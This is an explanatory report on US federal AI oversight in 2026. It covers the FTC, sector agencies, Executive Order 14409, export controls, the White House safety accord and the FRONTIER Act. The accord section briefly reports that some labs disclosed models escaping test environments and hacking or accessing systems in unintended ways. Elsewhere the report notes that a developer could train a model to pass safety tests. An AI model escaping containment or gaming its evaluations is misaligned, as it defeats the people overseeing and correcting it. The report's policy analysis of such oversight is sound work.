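The FTC assumes that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal would be deceiving them. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC doesn't count ordinary hallucinations as deception, although a company could still face action for misstating how often they occur. A company can protect itself by disclosing the steering, but a line buried in the terms of service may not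 be enough.

The FTC applies this theory to Colorado's AI Act, which the state had revised before the draft came out. The agency is particularly concerned that even the revised act could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. A developer that could be liable for discriminatory results might adjust its model's answers to avoid them. If it did so without telling users, the FTC says, complying with Colorado law would be no defense. The agency argues that federal law implicitly preempts a state law that requires such deception. The FTC is using its own statute to challenge the kind of liability that the White House has asked Congress to block.

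The preemption theory looks weak. Arnold & Porter observe that a developer could often follow an anti-discrimination law and tell its users that it does. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, told the FTC that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which usually favors more regulation, asked the agency to withdraw the whole statement, calling it an attempt to exceed the powers Congress gave it.

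A policy statement doesn't bind courts. TechFreedom points out that the FTC's earlier statements, such as those on unfairness in 1980 and deception in 1983, summarized law that courts had already settled. No such decisions exist for AI. The draft may still influence developers, who can't be sure which answers the FTC will consider distorted. AI companies might also use the preemption theory to defend themselves against state regulators. But the draft does not address cyberattacks or loss of control, the risks that led to the autumn investigation.

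### What five other agencies can require

Other federal regulators have stronger powers than the FTC within narrower fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer finance, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws on job discrimination. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. All of them can apply existing law to AI, but several have recently lost staff, money or legal tools.

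| Agency | What it can require | An action involving AI | A change that affects enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Evidence that medical device software is safe and effective, usually before sale for higher-risk products; quality controls; injury reports | In January 2026, it relaxed its guidance on some software that supports doctors' decisions | A March 2025 plan cut about 3,500 jobs, though the government said it would spare product reviewers and inspectors |
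| SEC | Truthful statements to investors about AI; compliance by brokers and investment advisers with their usual duties | In April 2025, it sued the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that people did work he had attributed to AI | In June 2025, it withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software |
| CFPB | Specific reasons when a lender refuses credit, even if software made the decision; compliance with fair-lending law | In November 2025, it moved to drop disparate impact from its fair-lending rule | In July 2025, Congress cut the cap on its funding by nearly half |
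| EEOC | Compliance by employers with discrimination law when they use hiring software; it investigates complaints and can sue private employers | In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software automatically rejected older applicants | In September 2025, it told staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints |
| NHTSA | Compliance with vehicle safety standards; crash reports for automated driving; recalls of defective software | In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses, which NHTSA was investigating | It lost roughly a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025 |

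In the table, "disparate impact" means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than another without good reason. The alternative is to prove that somebody meant to discriminate, which can be nearly impossible with AI because a model may learn a biased pattern from past decisions without anyone intending it. An agency that abandons disparate impact still has authority over hiring or lending software, but it loses the most practical way to show that the software discriminates.

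The agencies also intervene at different times. The FDA can keep a higher-risk device off the market until it has reviewed the evidence. NHTSA can't do that with most vehicles, because manufacturers certify their own compliance and the agency orders a recall if it later finds a defect. Relying on existing agencies can therefore mean that some products need approval before they are sold, while problems with others are corrected after a crash.

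### One model in three products

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model and three companies build products with it. A device maker uses it to read chest scans, an online lender uses it to screen loan applicants, and a start-up gives it a personality and sells it as a companion chatbot.

The device maker answers to the FDA. It must test the finished product on the scans and patients it is intended for, and keep control over its suppliers, including the model's developer. If the developer changes the underlying model, the device maker must work out whether the change affects safety and whether it needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, device makers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain updates in advance, but they can hardly plan for changes that another company makes without telling them. The obvious remedy is a contract that freezes the model version.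 The developer doesn't become a device manufacturer merely because a customer put its general-purpose model into a device.

The lender answers mainly to the CFPB and must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for its decision. A low score from the model is not a sufficient reason. If nobody can explain why the model turned an applicant down, the lender shouldn't use it for that decision. The FTC shares authority over non-bank lenders like this one, but has none over banks, which Congress left to other regulators.

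The CFPB also has some power over companies that provide services to lenders, which could include a vendor of credit-scoring software. But the law excludes suppliers of support services that businesses of all kinds buy, and the developer of a general-purpose model would have a good argument that the exclusion applies to it.

No sector agency is responsible for the companion chatbot. If the start-up claimed that the chatbot treated depression, the FDA could regulate it as a medical device, but a company can avoid this by marketing its chatbot for friendship instead of therapy. That leaves the FTC, which can act on false claims about safety or on design choices that cause substantial injury. It also enforces the children's privacy law, which requires parental consent before a service collects personal data from children under 13. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including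 OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It did so under its power to conduct studies, which need not lead to enforcement. State attorneys general have gone further by filing lawsuits.

So each of the three products falls under a federal agency, although the one responsible for the chatbot has the weakest tools. But the developer may have trained the model a year before any of the products existed, and its staff may have used the model to write code or run experiments in the meantime. The developer did not have to show any of the agencies a safety test at that stage. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, can examine models, but it cannot issue rules.

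The FTC can regulate some AI development indirectly. It has occasionally ordered a company to delete a model because of how the company obtained the training data. In 2021, for instance, it made the photo app Everalbum destroy facial recognition models built with users' pictures. Those orders concerned broken promises about data, and they don't give the FTC authority to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train.

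The SEC can also influence developers indirectly once they sell shares to the public, because they must then disclose material risks and can't mislead investors about them. This is why Anthropic described the FTC's investigation in its filing. Securities law gives outsiders information they might otherwise never see. But a company that candidly tells its shareholders about a dangerous model has met its duty to them and can keep using the model.

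The FTC could also, in principle, stop a release by asking a federal court for an injunction. It can do this when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and a practice can be unfair even if it is only *likely* to cause substantial injury. If the agency learned that a developer was about to release a model that would readily help criminals empty bank accounts, it could ask a judge to intervene. Curi reports that Ferguson has said companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, and an injunction is the closest thing he has to a way to enforce that view.

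The FTC would be a poor substitute for a safety regulator. It would have to learn of a model's danger in time, although no general federal statute requires developers to send it their test results. It would then need to convince a judge that consumers couldn't avoid the injury and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh it. The developer could argue that criminals would cause the harm, much as Ferguson argued in Rytr's favor. If a developer kept the model for its own staff, the FTC would find it even harder to identify a practice that injured consumers.

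### Industry-led standards and who can enforce them

The White House hopes to govern AI partly through industry-led standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing software or documenting risks. Committees of company engineers, academics and officials usually write these standards, and private organizations publish them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify that a company follows it. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the same year.

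An auditor can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it can't fine anyone or take a product off the market. Somebody else has to make the standard binding before those penalties are possible.

An agency can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a regulation. The FDA's current quality rules for medical devices, which took effect in February 2026, incorporate an international standard, ISO 13485, so a device maker that ignores the standard now breaks federal law. This is the strongest example in favor of the White House's approach, because the FDA got detailed rules without having to write them itself, and it has inspectors to check compliance. But it worked because Congress had already given the FDA authority over devices, and no agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

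Buyers can also demand compliance in a contract, and the federal government is a large buyer. Courts sometimes treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. States can reward compliance too. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a possible defense if they substantially follow NIST's framework.

The FTC can enforce a standard when a company says that it follows one and doesn't. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. If a signatory advertised its commitments and then ignored them, the FTC could treat that as deception. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less. A developer that publishes a detailed safety plan gives the FTC more to check than one that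 publishes nothing, so enforcement based only on promises can discourage the more careful companies from making them.

A committee also couldn't yet standardize safety tests for frontier models. Engineers know a great deal about how to test a car's brakes, but they don't yet agree on which tests would show that a highly capable model is safe to run.

### Regulatory sandboxes and the SANDBOX Act

In Part V, the White House also recommends regulatory sandboxes for AI applications. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a new product for a limited time under relaxed rules and closer supervision. The company can find out whether the product works before meeting every requirement, and the test helps the regulator learn whether the relaxed requirements were necessary. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known sandbox in 2016.

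Utah already has a sandbox for AI. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first batch of renewals in each drug class before the AI worked alone. The trial could show whether patients get their medicine sooner and how often the AI makes mistakes, which Utah could not have learned while its rules prevented the trial.

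Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version in September 2025. Under his SANDBOX Act, a company that develops or uses AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, to have a federal agency's rule waived or modified. The company would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce those risks. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule. If that agency missed its review deadline, it would be treated as having no objection.

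A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. The office would also report to Congress on which rules lawmakers should change or repeal based on the trials.

The power to overrule sector agencies is hard to reconcile with the White House's own case for them, since Kratsios defends them for their expertise. If the FDA's staff concluded that a waiver would endanger patients, it is not clear why a small policy office should be able to overrule them. The deadline would make this worse at agencies that have lost staff, since an application could succeed because nobody had time to read it.

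There is also a reasonable case for letting a White House office grant exceptions to agency rules. Agencies get the blame when a product they allowed hurts someone but seldom when a useful product arrives late, so they may be too reluctant to grant exceptions themselves. An outside office could correct for that. A waiver with strict reporting duties might even give an agency better data than it gets from companies that follow the ordinary rules. Much would depend on whether the office required such reporting and ended trials that went badly.

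The SANDBOX Act would most affect products that agencies already regulate in detail, such as medical software and consumer loans. A frontier developer would have little reason to apply for a waiver before training a model, because hardly any federal safety rules apply to training.

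## Did the administration keep to this position after March 2026?

The administration kept to this position in the narrow sense that, by early December 2026, it had not created a federal rulemaking body for AI. But White House and security officials, rather than the sector agencies, dealt with the most capable models, mostly through voluntary arrangements with the companies. In June the government went further and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily.

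| Date in 2026 | Action | New rulemaking body? | Binding duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Commerce Department agreements to test models | No | No |
| June | Executive Order 14409 | No | No |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | No | Yes, on one company |
| July–August | Plans for a self-regulatory organization | Possibly, but they stalled | No |
| August | Voluntary testing framework | No | No |
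| September | Accord with six AI companies | No | No |
| October | "Super Intelligence Force" | No | No |

### The order Trump cancelled in May

The Commerce Department moved first, announcing agreements in early May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this "a sharp change" from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

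The agreements did not conflict with the March clause, which leaves room for voluntary testing, but they showed that officials no longer wanted to wait until a model was part of a product. One reason was Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials and business leaders, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

The White House had also drafted an executive order, but Trump cancelled its release in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* is less specific, reporting that the cancelled version had "stricter requirements" and that some people in the negotiations wanted a mandatory system.

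A president generally can't impose a duty on private companies unless a statute authorizes it, so a mandatory 90-day review would have needed one and would probably have ended up in court. A voluntary review would have avoided that problem.

A source told Axios that Sacks got the testing window cut to 30 days, kept the system voluntary and limited it to advanced models. Trump signed the narrower order on 2 June, more than a week after cancelling the first.

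### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order is mainly about cybersecurity. Its third section, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), deals with frontier models and sets up a process in several steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
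2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be some time before the public does, though news reports usually describe it as a review before release. A developer can decline to take part at any step.

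Section 3(c) is closest to the March clause. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Axios reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this language.

The clause has limited force. It prevents officials from claiming licensing power under section 3, but it doesn't stop them from using a different law to block a model. Trump could also revoke it with another order. Like the December order, this order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government.

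Other parts of the order are binding, but only on the government. Trump told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue mandatory directives to civilian agencies on protecting their systems. He told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Three days later he signed a national security memorandum directing defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI.

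The order creates no rulemaking body and imposes no duties on developers. It relies on existing agencies, as the White House recommended in March, but they are not the sector regulators that Michael Kratsios defended in January. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, and the order gives the FTC no specific task.

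The Congressional Research Service points out that the voluntary system could miss important risks if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so the system would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Trump provided no new money for the system.

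### Export controls on Anthropic

The government did impose a binding restriction on a developer that same month, using export controls to block foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, Claims Journal reports.

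Export law lets the government require a license before a company shares certain technology with foreigners, in some cases even when they are in the United States. An AI company can't easily check the nationality of every user, so a rule restricting foreigners' access may leave it little choice but to switch a model off for everyone.

The government's action was consistent with the wording of the March clause, since it used an existing power and created no new body. It is much harder to reconcile with Sacks's reasons for the clause. He objected to making companies wait for officials' approval, and in this case officials had a model withdrawn after it was in use. Section 3(c) of the June order did not help Anthropic, because the controls were based on a different law.

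The episode may also affect how companies respond to the voluntary process. Handing over a model early shows the government what it might want to restrict, which gives developers a reason to stay out. But some may cooperate in the hope of avoiding a sudden order later. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects compliance, but makes no prediction. With only one public case, it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

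### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official told Semafor that officials completed the voluntary process on schedule, by 1 August. On 4 August the White House went through it with invited companies. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details.

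What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Their descriptions in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) include these points:

- A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The document has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk.
- Nothing in the document restricts open models, which anyone can download, once a developer has released them.
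- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but it leaves out the months when a company may already be using an early version internally.

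The exclusion of open models is a bigger gap. A developer can withdraw or fix a closed model if a problem turns up after release, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one with similar abilities. The case for the exclusion is that an American review wouldn't cover Chinese open models, so it might slow down domestic developers without keeping dangerous models off the internet. That would be a good argument against a long compulsory review, but it is less convincing against an optional 30-day one.

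CBS News reports that the White House had still not published the document as of 10 September. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that Trump's order did not require publication. The order does classify the underlying cyber tests, with good reason, since detailed results could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the definition of a covered model or to the terms on which a company takes part.

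The secrecy is possible only because the process is voluntary. Federal agencies generally can't enforce an unpublished rule against a company, and a binding rule would normally have required public comment. The voluntary process let the White House avoid the delays of rulemaking, but outsiders lost the chance to see the rules and object to them. Semafor observed that companies the White House hadn't briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Large AI companies already know the terms and a new competitor may not, even though the administration worries about rules that favor incumbents.

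### A FINRA for AI

By July, companies and investors were complaining that the government's interventions were unpredictable. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body under federal oversight in which independent technical experts would review AI models. The industry would pay for the body, which would work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the plan.

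Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration. People familiar with it told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that it would create an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but one of those people said Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

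Both plans resembled FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers. FINRA inspects its members, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC can approve, change or veto FINRA's rules. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership can lose its business.

FINRA has this power because of laws Congress passed. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) explains that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. The Maloney Act later extended this approach to trading outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become clear,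 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules.

Trump could not reproduce this by executive order. He could invite AI companies to form an organization and tell officials to work with it, but without a new law he couldn't make membership compulsory, so a company that disliked the organization's rules could leave. He also couldn't give the SEC authority over AI models, because the SEC's powers come from statutes about securities.

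The administration drafted an executive order that could have led it away from this position, but the order stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the draft had circulated internally and called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models. If Congress had later given that organization compulsory powers, it would have been close to the kind of body the White House opposed in March, even if it was formally private. The draft shows that some officials were willing to consider such an organization, and its failure to advance suggests that they did not persuade the rest.

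#### Whether the Constitution allows it

Opponents also argue that such a body would be unconstitutional, partly because Congress generally can't give private parties coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, but a private AI regulator that could block a model's release would have comparable power over a company.

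Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how people who exercise real executive authority get their posts. The president nominates the most senior of them and the Senate confirms them. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in this way. If that makes FINRA unlawful, a copy of it for AI would be unlawful too. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in a court brief, and he does not cite a ruling that accepts it.

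The reply is that courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation as long as public officials supervise them and make the final decisions. Frazier accepts this but argues that closer agency supervision brings back more of the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

He would therefore have private organizations develop tests and audit the labs. Each organization would specialize in one danger and answer to an existing agency. One for cyberattacks might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Federal agencies could penalize a company or stop a release, but a private organization could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed its decision before it took effect. The Commerce Department's testing center would set the minimum standard for all the private organizations, which should make it harder for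 a developer to seek out the most lenient evaluator.

This design answers the delegation argument fairly well. It also weakens Morgan's argument, because an evaluator who can only recommend a penalty exercises much less government power than one who can impose it. So the constitutional objections seem to justify limiting a private regulator's powers, but not ruling out private regulators altogether. But neither CISA nor the health department can currently order a developer to keep a model off the market. Congress would first have to give them that power, which the March clause would allow.

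### The accord of 29 September

The administration chose a looser arrangement. By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

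Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is just the president's preferred name for AI. Researchers normally reserve the term for AI far more capable than people.

Trump published the accord on his social network. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

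- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
- **An internal check.** A team inside the company verifies that the controls work and that colleagues fix the problems they find.
- **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
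- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They committed to the measures and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations.

The accord goes beyond most existing federal rules by covering training, which sector agencies hardly regulate. It also addresses the escapes from test environments that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and it fits the White House's March preference for industry-led standards.

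The accord provides no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, which is a different problem from a company neglecting its own controls. In Mascellino's account of the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, with no duty to publish them or send them to the government. A company could therefore break the accord without anyone outside finding out.

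If the breach did become public, laws against deceiving consumers and investors might apply. Officials could also restrict the company's models, as they did with Anthropic's in June. These pressures are real, but the accord did not create them.

The signatories disagreed with the administration about what came next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start.

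### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Only Congress could authorize it to issue binding regulations.

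Its leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating at least two of the companies that signed the accord, which could make them take his requests seriously. But he is working with the companies on voluntary commitments while his agency decides whether they broke the law, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the commitments and the investigations affect each other.

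On 3 December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for a "nonbinding accord", as Semafor described it in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

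Dates make the promises easier to check, because the public can ask in January whether each company has named an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then give the auditor little access or time. Four weeks is also a short time to find a suitable auditor.

### CAISI becomes CAISSI

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the new name did not change its powers.

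A change in who the center answers to may matter more. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the headline, this was raising concerns about independence.

The center is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so it was never independent in the way a court is. It is also normal for the White House to coordinate work that several departments share. But an informal arrangement leaves little record of who asked for what. If the center played down a dangerous test result, or exaggerated one from a company the president disliked, outsiders would struggle to find out whether the White House had intervened. The AP story does not establish that this has happened, but the risk is greater because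 the agreements with the labs don't require the center to publish its results.

### How far the position moved

The administration has kept to the clause on rulemaking bodies, which was easy because it could intervene without creating one. The government tested models before release, negotiated over their safety controls and forced one company to restrict its products. By June, it was clear that the clause was not a promise to leave frontier developers alone.

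Officials also changed their minds about when the government should examine AI. In March the White House recommended relying on agencies that mostly examine finished applications. By August it wanted to see the most capable closed models before their release, at least those that might be dangerous in a cyberattack. This was a substantial concession to people who argued that the sector agencies would see such models too late. But the White House has not made the review a legal duty, and Sacks's success in cutting it to an optional 30 days shows how much resistance remained.

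Informal oversight is faster than rulemaking. Officials designed the testing process in two months, and an agency would have needed much longer to write an equivalent regulation. But the informal approach leaves companies uncertain. A developer can't read the full testing terms unless the government invites it, and it has no set procedure for contesting an official's request. These complaints also led some of the largest AI companies to support a new regulator in July.

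Trump's attitude to legislation has changed the most. In March his White House said it wanted to turn its recommendations into a law he could sign. By the end of September he was still resisting new federal safety legislation, according to Duball, who describes the accord as a stopgap for such legislation. Congress can still write a safety law, and several members have proposed giving binding powers to the Commerce Department, which already houses the testing center.

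## Which bills would give a federal office power over frontier developers?

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any bill giving a federal office power over frontier developers. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, with four colleagues. The bill would have a new Commerce Department official write rules for large AI companies and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatened a catastrophe.

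The bill grew out of a much longer draft from June, and Trahan revised it in November. Another group of House members and a group of senators have worked on rival proposals.

| Proposal (2026) | Office that acts | Binding rules? | Power to correct or block? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The center's own standards would be voluntary | No section on emergency orders | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
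| FRONTIER Act, July | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; the Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Yes, on safety plans, outside reviewers and coverage | The Secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on three subjects, with no end date |
| Trahan's revision, November | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Bill text to follow | Adds corrective orders | Federal minimum; stronger state laws survive |
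| SAFE AI Act outline, November | The sponsors' announcement names none | Bill text to follow | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Federal minimum; stronger state laws survive |
| Senate talks, as of September | Under negotiation | No text | The government could block a release, and the company could sue | Overrides state AI laws |

### The June draft

Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan agreed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act for comment as a discussion draft, which nobody has formally introduced. The 269-page draft also covered teacher training, workforce data and data center cooling.

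The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have written CAISI into law, so a later administration could not simply close it. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed its director. The center would have tested American and foreign models, analyzed audit reports and developed voluntary standards. The bill's binding duties applied to companies. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists reporting obligations, mandatory third-party audits, possible civil penalties and whistleblower protections.

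This was close to the White House's March recommendations, since the federal office itself would mostly have tested and advised. But Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

Critics on the other side objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea of blocking state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers.

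### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The sponsors then separated the frontier provisions from the rest and strengthened them. They introduced the resulting bill, now H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Sacks's complaint in October was about a threshold ten times lower. The bill sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

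- **Frontier developers** are all companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also publish a safety plan, follow it, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
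- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed reviewer to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

The June draft defined a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. It would not have covered a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, however capable its models. The July bill puts such a laboratory in the lowest tier. Without revenue, the laboratory can't reach the higher tiers even if it spends $20 billion on training, so it would never need a safety plan or an outside reviewer.

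The tiers address much of the objection that fixed costs would overwhelm start-ups. Few small companies can afford to train a model of this size, and the expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least a billion dollars.

The thresholds could also become too high. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation but not lower them, so if better algorithms made it possible to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, which makes little sense if the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds.

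### Rules, audits and reports

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the regulations through ordinary public notice and comment. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, rules for licensing outside reviewers, and criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to require a new report.

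The sponsors call this power "narrow" in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but its breadth would depend on the minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets. A company's plan must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. If the Under Secretary required only a paragraph on each subject, companies would still set their own standards, but a stricter Under Secretary could specify what counts as an adequate test. The bill also has a drafting gap. According to the summary, plans must conform to the Under Secretary's regulations, but the section that creates the duty to have a plan, and the penalty for breaking it, doesn't mention them.

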